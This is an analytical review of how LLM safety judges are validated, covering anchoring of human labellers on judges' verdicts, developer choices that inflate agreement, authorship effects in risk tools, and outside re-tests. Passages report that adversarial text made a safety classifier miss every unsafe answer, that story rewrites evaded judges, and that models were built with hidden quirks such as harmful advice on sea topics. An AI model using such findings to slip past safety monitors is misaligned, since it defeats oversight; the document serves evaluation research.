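A ratio of 1.3 would be hard to notice in a judge's raw agreement. If the labeller in the table of 200 outputs adopts the judge's verdict on one false alarm and one missed violation, the diagnostic odds ratio rises from 21 to 28.5, a ratio of about 1.36, while raw agreement rises only from 90% to 91% and kappa from 0.49 to 0.54. Review bias in AI validations would be a minor problem if it were no larger than the average in medicine, but experiments with language models suggest that it can be much larger.

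### Experiments with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. Most of them labelled excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. There were 200 excerpts, and each could have several of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", or none. Five people read each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

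One group saw only the excerpt. Other groups also saw GPT-4's labels, shown as a list of "suggested tags", as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1. Everyone who saw suggestions could reject them.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, ran a smaller experiment in which four policy experts assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and another with GPT-4's topics already marked, which they were told to check and correct. Each of the four transcripts was labelled unaided by one expert and with GPT-4's topics by another, so the two conditions covered the same text.

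| Result | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues: share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| Same study: GPT-4's F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Same study: Llama's F1 score | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Choi and colleagues: average kappa between expert and GPT-4 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Same study: GPT-4's precision | 44% | 71% |
| Same study: GPT-4's recall | 58% | 80% |

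F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1. In both experiments, the model's labels were the same in the two columns, so its measured accuracy rose only because people had seen those labels before choosing their own.

Some labels changed far more than the average. GPT-4's F1 score on "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76. People who saw no suggestions gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list gave it to 19. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce their influence, since the majority chose at least 81% of GPT-4's labels however the screen presented them.

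The experiment with experts is less precise. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats each paragraph as separate evidence, although only four people did the labelling. Kappa was also higher with suggestions for all four experts and all four transcripts, which is more convincing. It rose from 0.60 to 0.62 for one expert and from 0.29 to 0.84 for another, though some of that difference is due to the different transcripts they read. The result suggests that expertise doesn't reliably protect against the effect, a question Schroeder and colleagues had left open in their study of online workers.

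Neither experiment was about safety, and both used tasks with many possible labels and room for interpretation. People may be less easily swayed when the question is whether a chatbot gave instructions for making a weapon. The experiments also used older versions of GPT-4 and Llama. Labellers would probably disagree with newer judges less often, and so have fewer occasions to abandon their own answer, but they may also trust those judges more.

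Using suggestions from a different model might not solve the problem. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 score of 0.62, which is higher than either model scored against unaided people. If models tend to interpret the labels similarly, suggestions from one could move people's labels closer to the other's.

### Why approving a verdict is weaker evidence than labelling afresh

A labeller who approves the metric's verdict may have reached the same view independently or may only have found the verdict acceptable. Both count as matches in the agreement figure. The second kind of approval is easy to give in good faith on borderline outputs, where either label is defensible.

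The experiments show roughly how often people accept a suggestion. Experts chose 44% of GPT-4's topics when unaided and 71% when they saw the suggestions, so they accepted about half of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out. For the online workers' majority labels, the same calculation gives 68% to 78%.

Suppose a labeller in the example of 200 outputs also defers to the judge in half the cases where they would otherwise disagree. Without seeing the judge's verdicts, this labeller would disagree with it on 20 outputs. When shown the verdicts, they accept six of the 12 false alarms as unsafe and four of the eight missed violations as safe.

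| | Labelled afresh | Verdict shown first |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 50% | 75% |
| Recall | 60% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.75 |

The judge's decisions are the same in both columns. Half of its flags were false alarms by the labeller's own unaided standard, but a reader of the second column would think only a quarter were.

Showing labellers the verdict also makes good and bad judges harder to tell apart. If a labeller would agree with the judge on a share a of outputs without seeing its verdict, and adopts the verdict on a share s of the rest after seeing it, the measured agreement is a + s(1 − a). When s is one half, showing the verdict raises agreement from 90% to 95% for a good judge and from 50% to 75% for a bad one, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 20. Readers can't recover a from the measured agreement because s is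 unknown. A reported 95% could mean that a is 90% and s is one half, or that a is 75% and s is four-fifths.

If a paper describes people as "verifying", "reviewing" or "correcting" the judge's labels, the wording suggests that they started from the judge's verdict. A low correction rate is then weak evidence that the judge is accurate, unless the paper also reports how people labelled the same outputs without seeing the verdict.

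### Whether suggestions correct human mistakes

Developers can reasonably reply that people make mistakes too. Someone skimming a long transcript may miss a single dangerous instruction, and a judge that flags it gives them a chance to correct the label. In that case, the extra agreement reflects the judge's accuracy, and labelling afresh would understate it. In the example, suppose the labeller was wrong about seven of the 20 disputed outputs and right about the other 193 outputs. The judge's true accuracy is then 93.5%, so labelling afresh gives a figure 3.5 points too low, while showing the labeller the verdict gives one 1.5 points too high.

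*Soda-Eval* (2024), a study of how to evaluate chatbot conversations, includes an experiment in which annotators first rated a reply without help. They then saw the problems that GPT-4 had detected, or a note that it had found none, and could revise their rating. The ratings moved towards GPT-4's and overall agreement improved, though the effect varied considerably between annotators. *Soda-Eval* presents this as a benefit to the annotators. But the ratings would also move towards GPT-4's if annotators were deferring to it, so the movement can't show that the ratings became more accurate.

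Carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole effect that Schroeder and colleagues found. A slip by one person in five rarely changes a majority, yet the majority labels changed a great deal. People who saw suggestions also did no better on the questions with a widely agreed answer, which the team included to check understanding. The failure rate on these was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between conditions. Still, five people choosing from a list of 20 labels could all overlook the same one. Some of the 15 extra uses of "Basing decisions on data" may therefore have been correct, but the experiment had no answer key to check them against.

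The first stage of the study by Choi and colleagues suggests that reviewers notice what a model proposes more readily than what it leaves out. Two experts drew up a list of topics after seeing GPT-4's list, and two worked without it. The pair who saw GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted topics, seldom added any, and finished with 12, while the other pair finished with 27. All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance. This is weak evidence because each group had only two people, but someone reviewing a safety judge's list of violations might similarly remove false alarms and overlook violations that the judge missed.

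A direct test would mix deliberately wrong verdicts in with the real ones. Labellers who rejected the wrong verdicts and accepted the right ones would be using the judge to correct their own mistakes, while labellers who accepted both would be deferring to it. Neither Schroeder and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues did this. Without such a test, the two-step procedure in *Soda-Eval* has a clear advantage over showing the verdict from the start, because it preserves each person's unaided rating. A developer could report agreement with those first ratings and list later revisions separately, so others can judge whether the revisions corrected mistakes.

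## Checking the developer's other choices

A developer can hire outside labellers, hide the judge's verdicts from them and still influence the agreement figure. The developer usually picks which outputs people label, writes and revises the rubric, decides what happens when labellers disagree, and chooses which statistic appears in the abstract. Each of these choices can raise the figure even if every labeller is honest and has no stake in the judge.

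### Choosing and dropping outputs

The mix of outputs in a sample can make a useless grader look good. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had language models grade security reports about invented cloud computing systems. Some reports were correct and the rest had planted flaws. With one rubric, the grader failed nearly everything, passing 5.6% of correct reports and catching 98.6% of flawed ones. Its accuracy was 52% on an evenly split sample, close to chance, but would be 89% if nine reports in ten were flawed. Asgari and colleagues warn that developers often build validation sets by planting defects, which produces samples made up mostly of flawed reports.

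A developer can also choose outputs that are too easy to label, such as blunt refusals and openly dangerous instructions. Outside labellers can't correct for this, because they label only the outputs they receive.

Some researchers drop the outputs that labellers disagreed about, reasoning that these have no clear right answer. In the earlier example with 30 disputed outputs out of 200, the judge's raw agreement was 87.5% when a third person settled the disputes. If the developer drops the 30 instead, raw agreement rises to 94.1%. The higher figure is accurate for clear outputs, but in use the judge will also have to score borderline ones.

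Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, show how much dropping items can raise measured accuracy. They tested four safety judges on chatbots' answers to harmful requests and found an average accuracy of about 57%. When they kept only the 41 requests on which the judges had done best, the average rose to 70%, with the same judges and human labels. They did this openly, to build a benchmark that judges can score more reliably. A developer who removed the hardest requests without disclosing it would get the same increase, but part of it would be due to luck and wouldn't recur on new answers.

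### Revising the rubric

Developers rarely get a rubric right the first time, because reading outputs changes their minds about what it should contain. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The model had to identify well-known people, companies and other entities in tweets. The participants marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that matched their marks.

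The participants' standards changed as they worked, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model tended to produce. For example, two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

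The study had only nine participants, all volunteers recruited through Twitter, so it can't show how common drift is among people who build safety judges. Drift also isn't necessarily a mistake. One participant said "it's hard to know until you see it", and real outputs reveal gaps in a rubric.

Drift becomes a problem when a developer revises the rubric while looking at the judge's verdicts and then validates the judge on the same outputs. Suppose a judge keeps passing replies that give risky medical advice but also suggest seeing a doctor. The developer decides these replies are tolerable and adds a rule that suggesting a doctor makes the advice safe. Outside labellers who apply the new rule will agree with the judge more often, even though the judge hasn't improved. Reese and colleagues reduced this risk by revising their definitions on practice cases.

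Later experiments suggest that changing the rubric can greatly affect results. Asgari and colleagues changed the rubric while keeping the same judge and reports. Six hand-written checks passed about 96% of correct reports, while 12 checks written by a language model passed about 4%. Both sets rejected every flawed report. Using a different judge model changed these results by only a few percentage points. Most of the model-written checks that failed correct reports required something that wasn't part of the task, such as advice on fixing a problem. Small errors also added up because a report had to pass every check. If their errors were independent, ten checks that each wrongly failed 5% of correct reports would together pass only about 60% of them.

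The hand-written checks had an advantage because the paper's team wrote them with the planted flaws in mind. But Asgari and colleagues also found a large effect on a public dataset that other people had labelled. A judge with ten general checks passed 41% of the answers that people considered faithful to their sources, compared with 81% for a judge with no checklist.

They also asked language models to review and improve the rubrics without showing them any human labels. After these revisions, the share of correct reports that passed under the hand-written rubric fell from 97% to 6%. Of the 186 checks the models deleted across the experiments, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing a correct report. A developer who lets a model revise a rubric may therefore lose its most useful checks.

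*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without human labels made judges agree more with one another but no more with humans. The paper is also a good example of how to report a late change. It states that its rule for selecting which clauses to rewrite changed after a rehearsal but before any evaluation. A validation paper can likewise state whether its last rubric revision came before or after evaluation began.

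Judges don't always follow a changed rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations, so a judge that followed them would have reversed every verdict. The judge tested did so for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria and researchers checked them by hand, but some may still have been faulty. If a judge partly ignores its rubric, revising the rubric can move the outside labellers towards verdicts that the judge would have given anyway.

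### Settling disagreements and choosing a statistic

A developer who settles the labellers' disagreements can also raise the agreement figure. In the example with 30 disputed outputs, siding with the judge on 20 of them instead of 15 would raise raw agreement from 87.5% to 90%. The developer could still truthfully report that outsiders had labelled every output.

Developers make more choices after the labels are collected. Lilienfeld and Jones (2008), in *Allegiance Effects in Assessment*, describe how researchers who study psychological tests decide which participants to exclude, which cut-offs to use and whether to report subgroups separately. Researchers can make each decision in good faith and still get results that flatter the test. Lilienfeld and Jones cite a study of medical trials that found about 20% of measured outcomes went unreported. Among trial authors who insisted they had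 reported everything, 32% had mentioned an outcome in their methods section that was missing from their results. Readers of a validation paper can make the same comparison by checking whether every judge, category and measure in the methods section also appears in the results.

The scale and pass mark also matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed most with people when grading from 0 to 5. When Asgari and colleagues graded from 1 to 5 and passed only reports that scored 5, three judges passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the same correct reports.

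A developer who tries many versions and reports the best score will overstate performance, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose ten versions of a judge's prompt each have a true agreement rate of 85%, and the developer tests them on 100 outputs. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score between 90% and 91% on average. The overstatement would usually be smaller in practice, because similar prompts make many of the same mistakes.

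### The authorship effect in violence risk tools

Research on violence risk tools gives some idea of how much a developer's involvement can matter when the developer doesn't decide the outcome labels. Clinicians and courts use these tools to estimate whether a patient or prisoner will be violent or commit another crime. A validation study compares people's risk scores with what they later did. The authorship effect, also called the allegiance effect, is a tool's tendency to perform better in studies by its own designers.

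*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (Blair, Marcus and Boccaccini, 2008) reviewed studies of three tools. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) covered nine tools, with 104 samples from 83 studies, and measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher for more accurate tests.

| Comparison | Designers' studies | Independent studies |
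|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues: correlation between score and reoffending | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Singh and colleagues: diagnostic odds ratio (95% interval) | 6.22 (4.68 to 8.26) | 3.08 (2.45 to 3.88) |
| Same study: tools that use a fixed formula | 5.38 | 2.56 |
| Same study: tools that guide a clinician's judgement | 8.60 | 5.07 |
| Same study: translators counted as designers | 4.45 | 3.04 |

A tool with twice the odds ratio isn't necessarily twice as accurate. If a tool identified people who reoffended and people who didn't equally well, an odds ratio of 6.22 would mean that it classified about 71% of people correctly, and 3.08 would mean about 64%.

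Biased outcome labels probably explain little of this gap. Reoffending was measured by charges, arrests or convictions in eight of the 12 samples from tools' designers and 61 of the 92 independent ones, or about two-thirds of each. Designers don't decide who is charged, arrested or convicted, so their hopes can't have biased those outcomes. In most of the other samples, the outcome was an incident in an institution or came from several sources, which leaves more room for judgement. Singh and colleagues didn't report the gap separately for the samples that used only official records.

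The size of the effect is uncertain because only 12 samples came from designers. The main analysis grouped people at moderate risk with those at high risk. When Singh and colleagues grouped them with people at low risk instead, the effect was no longer clear. The designers' samples and the independent ones also covered different tools. For example, 21 of the independent samples tested the Psychopathy Checklist, which wasn't originally meant to predict violence, and none of the designers' samples did. The gap still appears within each type of tool in the table, but neither difference is statistically significant.

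Some of the disagreement about the effect comes from people with a stake in the answer. Singh and colleagues describe how the designers of two of the tools in the earlier review reanalysed the evidence, adding unpublished studies and removing overlapping samples. The designers found similar accuracy whoever had run the study, but didn't test the difference statistically. In *Sources of Variability in Estimates of Predictive Validity* (2011), Andrews, Bonta and colleagues found that their own family of tools performed better in studies by researchers with an allegiance to it. They suggested that these researchers used the tools more faithfully. The effect was no longer significant after they allowed for whether a study was Canadian.

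Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, a later review of 36 validation studies. Nearly all the studies measured reoffending through arrests, charges, convictions or imprisonment. Accuracy was typically higher in small studies and in those with a developer as co-author. Developers had taken part in only nine studies, but these covered about 70% of the participants, so a large sample does not show that a study is independent. Fazel and colleagues also compare the tools unfavourably with OxRec, a newer tool that Fazel helped to develop.

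### Possible explanations for the effect

The most favourable explanation for the gap between designers' results and independent ones is that designers use their tools properly. They know the manual and may train scorers more carefully. Their results would then show how well a tool can perform when used properly, and the lower independent results would partly reflect poor use. Singh and colleagues found no sign that differences in training or in agreement between scorers explained the gap, but many studies gave little detail. This explanation should matter less for an automated judge, because anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and settings should get nearly the same verdicts. An outsider who uses a newer version of the model or rewrites the prompt, however, is testing a different judge.

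Designers may also study people who resemble those they built the tool for. Nine of the designers' 12 samples counted only violent offences, compared with 39 of the 92 independent samples. When Singh and colleagues allowed for the type of offence and for participants' age and ethnicity, the estimated effect didn't shrink, but it was no longer quite statistically significant. Developers of judges can easily make a similar choice by validating a judge on outputs from the chatbots they used while building it.

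Selective publication is another likely cause. A designer who finds that a tool performs badly may not publish the study. Lilienfeld and Jones argue that only authors' own decisions not to submit would produce a gap between designers and outsiders, because journals that reject disappointing results would affect both groups. Singh and colleagues found a significant effect only in journal articles, but only two of the designers' samples came from other sources, too few for a useful comparison. It is even easier for the developer of a judge to revise the judge after a poor result and report only the last attempt.

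A favourable choice of cut-off is less likely to explain the results for these tools, because Singh and colleagues used standard cut-offs throughout and asked the original researchers to reanalyse their data where necessary. In studies that used old case files, scorers who already knew who had reoffended could also have influenced the results, but designers were no more likely than other researchers to run such studies.

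Readers often couldn't tell from these studies that a designer was involved. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among their authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals asked authors to declare such conflicts. Designers can have a financial stake in their tools. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* mentions a commercial tool whose lead developer is an author of most of its validation studies and may receive royalties.

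### Falls in accuracy on new data

A prediction model is usually less accurate on new people, even when its developers run the test. *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2015) examined 127 new models and the studies that later tested them. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome received a higher score than one who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

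The median fall in AUC was 0.04 when the new study shared authors with the original and 0.05 when it had entirely different authors. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the new data. A model fits some accidental patterns in the data used to build it, and those patterns disappear in another group of people. The same can happen to a judge if its developer keeps adjusting the prompt until the verdicts match a particular set of labels.

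These results appear to conflict with the authorship effect, but the studies make different comparisons. Siontis and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell from the original study, and found a difference of only 0.01 in AUC between overlapping and different authors. Singh and colleagues compared designers' validation results with other people's, and found a gap of about 0.1 on a rough conversion to AUC. Blair and colleagues still found the authorship effect after excluding each tool's first validation, so it doesn't depend entirely on the original studies.

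The evidence on prediction models also has gaps. Siontis and colleagues found later tests of only 32 models, and entirely different authors had tested only 22 of those. Researchers may have tested the most promising models, and authors who retested their own models may have published only the better results. Still, the findings are a reason not to blame biased labels whenever a judge does worse in someone else's test.

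### Outside re-tests of safety judges

Researchers who didn't build a judge sometimes test it on outputs that its developer never used. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) did this in *Know Thy Judge* while separating the effect of new outputs from that of new labellers. They took 100 chatbot answers from a public dataset, half of which earlier annotators had labelled unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them in three styles without changing their meaning. The new human labels they collected for the rewritten answers matched the original labels 99% to 100% of the time, depending on the style.

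The table shows how four judges performed on the original answers and on the same answers rewritten as stories.

| Judge | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 83% → 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 70% → 63% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 92% → 90% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 93% → 91% |

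The human labels for the stories were the same as before, so the judges' results must have changed because of the outputs. The HarmBench classifier, which its developers had checked on 600 human-labelled samples, missed 18 of the 50 unsafe stories, up from six. Its accuracy fell by only eight percentage points because it also raised fewer false alarms. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved all four judges' accuracy.

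With only 50 unsafe answers, the smaller changes could easily be due to chance. But outputs made to mislead a judge had a much larger effect. WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original answers, missed all 50 unsafe ones after the team added text meant to mislead it. A developer who validated a judge only on ordinary outputs would not discover this weakness, no matter who labelled the outputs.

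Schwinn and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 6,642 human-labelled answers from four chatbots. They used five methods to get the chatbots to comply with harmful requests, from simply asking to automated attacks. To measure accuracy, they balanced the harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged about 57%, far below what earlier validations had led people to expect.

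The team's choice of answers explains some of this low figure. People labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642, or 22%, were harmful (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). The sample therefore contained many answers that one judge had misclassified and left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify.

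Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. Half of the flagged answers are harmful, and the other 900 answers are all safe. If another judge is right about 57 of the flagged answers and all of the other 900, its accuracy is 57% on the flagged answers and 95.7% overall. The overall figure isn't reassuring, since labelling everything "safe" would score 95%. But the 57% measures the judge's accuracy on a difficult selection of answers, not on everything the chatbot writes.

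False alarms matter a great deal when an attack produces many answers and counts as successful if a judge flags any of them. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. In one comparison, the attack that seemed most successful ranked last after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false alarms.

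The human labels in this re-test weren't fully independent either. The team labelled 2,370 answers itself and hired people through a labelling company for the other 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a quiz with ten pre-labelled examples, and the team agreed with 95% of the 90 assignments it reviewed. The team hadn't built the four judges, but it was arguing that judges are unreliable. Anyone who knew how the team had selected the answers also knew that a judge had flagged each one. If either of these made the team more inclined to label doubtful answers harmless, the judges would look worse than they are.

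The labellers also worked from the team's definition of harm. They counted partial compliance as harmful even if it came with warnings, and ignored whether the chatbot's instructions would work. A judge that looks for usable instructions would disagree with some of these labels even when working as intended. The outputs, the labellers and the definition all differed from those in the judges' original validations, so the drop in accuracy can't show whether the original labels were biased.

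An evaluator can separate the effect of changing the labellers from the effect of changing the outputs only if both groups label both sets of outputs. Suppose the developer's labels match the judge on 90% of the original outputs and 80% of new ones, while outsiders' labels match it on 87% and 77%. Agreement falls 13 percentage points between the developer's labels on the original outputs and the outsiders' labels on the new ones. The new outputs account for ten of those points and the change of labellers for three. Someone who saw only the 90% and the 77% might blame the developer's labels for the whole fall.

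## Comparing developers' and outsiders' labels on the same judge

Published studies that score one judge against both its developer's labels and outsiders' labels are hard to find, because most validations have only one set of labels. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, discloses that its five raters were not independent of the author. Its judge agreed with their combined ratings at a kappa of 0.78, but there are no outside labels for comparison. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) has labels from both its authors and outsiders, which match 78.9% of the time, but these labels are for a dataset and don't test a judge.

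Three other papers from 2026 report a judge's agreement both with a developer and with other people. In the most detailed one, the judge's kappa with the author was about twice its kappa with outside volunteers.

### Six raters and three judging tasks

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, compared their own method, SAR, with another team's, IA (Introspection Adapters). Both methods get a language model to describe its own hidden behaviour by adding a small trained component that makes it answer questions about itself. The comparison used models with a known quirk, such as a tendency to give harmful advice when a prompt touches on the sea.

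An LLM judge compared each answer with a one-sentence description of the real quirk and marked whether the answer described it. A second judge flagged failed answers that named a made-up behaviour, which the paper calls hallucinations. A third marked whether a correct answer described the quirk broadly or only repeated examples from the training data.

To check these judges, the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two frontier language models labelled samples of the answers. No rater saw the judge's verdict or which method produced an answer. All six worked from the same material, and the team fixed the written guidelines before labelling began. The table shows each judge's kappa with the raters.

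| Question | Answers sampled | First author | Volunteers' majority | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer describe the quirk? | 173 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Does a failed answer name a made-up behaviour? | 97 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Is a correct answer broad or narrow? | 69 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The main judge's agreement would count as "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale if the author had been the only rater, but with the volunteers it is below "moderate".

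The choice of rater also changed one of the paper's main results. The judge labelled 59% of IA's answers and 29% of SAR's as hallucinations, a ratio of 2.03. Kutsyk and Zieliński used the raters' labels to correct both rates. The ratio fell to 1.67 with all six raters, 1.62 with the AI raters and 1.27 with the volunteers, whose labels gave corrected rates of 51% and 40%. IA hallucinated more in every version, but the paper still says that SAR "roughly halves" hallucinations, when the raters' labels imply a reduction of between a fifth and two-fifths.

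Some corrections favoured SAR. For a model that had learned to bring up German nationalist history, the judge found correct descriptions in 9% of IA's answers and 3% of SAR's. Correcting these rates with labels from all the raters reversed the order, giving 15% for IA and 40% for SAR. Such large changes are unreliable because the raters had labelled only about seven answers for each combination of method and verdict.

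### Testing the case for author bias

The author agreed with the judge more than any other rater did on all three questions, which is what bias would produce. The author couldn't see the judge's verdicts, and so couldn't have copied them, but may have been able to tell which method wrote an answer. In the paper's examples, IA's answers often begin with "I will", while SAR's use phrases such as "I tend to" and "I can start to", which also appear in the prompts used to train SAR. Someone who had worked on those prompts might recognise the style.

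The corrected hallucination rates are weak evidence of this. The rate for SAR was 40% with the volunteers' labels, 37% with the AI raters' labels, and 35% with everyone's labels combined. The author's labels alone would therefore probably give a rate below 35%, but the paper doesn't report that rate.

Other results are evidence against bias. On the main question, the author and the two AI raters agreed with one another at kappas of 0.64 to 0.66, slightly above the author's 0.61 with the judge. If the author had leaned towards the judge's verdicts, the author should have agreed more with the judge than with the AI raters. A simpler explanation is that the author and the AI raters were good at the task and the volunteers were less skilled or less careful.

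The author wasn't especially lenient either. The main judge had already accepted every answer in the broad-or-narrow sample as a correct description. Of the 36 answers that the judge labelled broad, the author rejected ten as not describing the quirk at all, while one AI rater rejected two and the other rejected eight. One volunteer labelled 14 of these answers and rejected eight.

Lack of skill explains the other two questions less well. On made-up behaviours, GPT-5.6 Sol's kappa was close to the volunteers'. On broad and narrow answers, both AI raters agreed with the judge about as much as the volunteers did, and only the author agreed much more. The author's higher agreement could reflect bias, or it could reflect having helped to decide what "broad" meant, which the other raters had to work out from the guidelines.

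A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the author and the volunteers were not scored on the same answers. The volunteers labelled only 100 of the 173 answers for the main question. After the team dropped ties, 82 remained for that question, 60 for the question about made-up behaviours, and nine for the one about broad and narrow answers. Nine answers are too few to support any conclusion. The paper doesn't report the author's kappa on the answers that the volunteers labelled, so some of the gap could exist because the volunteers labelled harder answers.

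Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap on the main question. Assuming independent answers and equally common labels, a rough 95% interval for kappa is about 0.1 to 0.5 for the volunteers and 0.5 to 0.7 for the author. The intervals for made-up behaviours overlap much more.

The paper doesn't report how often the volunteers agreed with one another, which would help to show whether they were careless or had a consistent reading of their own. With three volunteers, a tie can occur only when exactly two of them labelled an answer, so two volunteers must have disagreed on at least 18 of the 100. The paper also doesn't state what relation the volunteers had to the authors. Only one rater was an author, and that person's habits may not be typical of developers.

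### Comparisons that show a smaller gap or the opposite one

In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) measured how often chatbots comfort a user instead of giving the practical help the user asked for. They scored 4,134 responses without knowing which model had written them. Two people hired through Prolific, a recruitment website, scored 191 of the same responses, and two LLM judges scored all of them. Ariel and Laban measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when scores are close but not identical.

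The judges seem to agree less with the outsiders than with the authors. When rating how badly comfort had displaced help, the two judges had kappas of 0.64 and 0.57 with the authors, while their average score had a kappa of 0.49 with the outsiders' average. But the authors' figures cover all the responses, and the outsiders' figure covers only the subset of 191. Scenarios in which the user wanted only sympathy made up 26% of that subset, compared with 15% of all responses, and outsiders and authors agreed least on responses to these scenarios.

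On the 191 responses, the outsiders' average scores agreed with the authors' scores as closely as the two authors agreed with each other (kappa 0.82 in both cases). Because the two groups scored so similarly, replacing one group's scores with the other's probably wouldn't change the judges' results much. Ariel and Laban have released the scores needed to check this.

In a third paper, the judge agreed less with the developer than with outsiders. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) used a judge to decide whether later astronomy papers had addressed research questions generated from earlier ones. A developer of one of the tested systems, who was not an expert, labelled 90 items without seeing the judge's labels or which system had written each question. A professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items.

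| Study | Judge's kappa with developers | Judge's kappa with outsiders | Same items? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutsyk and Zieliński, main question | 0.61 | 0.31 | Partly |
| Ariel and Laban, comfort in place of help | 0.57 and 0.64 (weighted) | 0.49 (weighted) | No |
| Mao, outcome of the question | 0.10 | 0.26 | Yes |

The developer in Mao's study decided that later papers had ignored nine of the 90 questions, while the professional team counted 24. Mao suggests that experts demand more before they accept that a paper has addressed a question. A stake in the result could also have contributed, because a generous reading makes AI-generated questions look more successful. Whatever the cause, the developer's leniency lowered agreement with this judge. The kappa between the developer's labels and the team's was only 0.17, so neither set is a firm standard.

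In the same study, two frontier models agreed at a kappa of 0.60, more than three times the agreement between the humans. Similar ways of interpreting text could also explain some of the agreement between the AI raters and the judge in the study of hidden quirks.

In a fourth paper, *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) examined whether their own involvement had affected the validation and found no sign that it had. They were studying whether chatbots give different advice to people with different Chilean names. LLM judges scored the advice from 1 to 5 for how technical and how helpful it was. Four authors and one outsider checked 198 responses, with three people rating each.

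The outsider agreed with the authors at least as well as the authors agreed with one another. For technicality, the average rank correlation was 0.35 in pairs that included the outsider and 0.28 in pairs of authors. For helpfulness, the figures were 0.19 and 0.12. If the authors had shared a private understanding of the scales, they should have agreed more with one another than with the outsider.

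This evidence is weaker than it appears. Each pair had only about 60 responses in common, so differences of 0.07 could easily be due to chance, and there was only one outsider. The authors agreed so little on helpfulness that they can hardly have shared much of a view, biased or not. More importantly, Abeliuk and colleagues compared the raters with one another but never scored the judges against each group separately. The judges' correlations with people, 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, use an average of three ratings, at least two of which always came from authors. The team also tried two judge models and, for each scale, kept the one that correlated better with these ratings.

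### Whether the developer is the right authority

When a judge agrees less with outsiders' labels than with its developer's, the developer can reply that the outsiders are wrong, and in a specialised area this may well be true. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that language models agreed with a senior researcher more than linguistics students did in every category tested. Low agreement with novices is therefore weak evidence against a judge. Lack of practice can also lower agreement. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator's chance-corrected agreement with two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11.

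But outsiders don't have to be experts to apply a rubric well. The people Ariel and Laban hired had no special training in the topics, yet after four worked examples and a comprehension check, their labels closely matched the authors'. This makes it harder to attribute every disagreement to inexperience when people are judging everyday advice, though not when they are judging whether a set of laboratory instructions would work.

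The developer's stronger argument is that a safety metric measures whatever its rubric defines, and the people who wrote the rubric know best what they meant. In the study of hidden quirks, the main judge's prompt counts "I have issues with response length" as a correct description of a model that tends to give very long answers. A careful volunteer might find that too vague. If the team has decided that such descriptions count, the volunteer's label misapplies the definition, and it would be unfair to mark the judge down for disagreeing with it.

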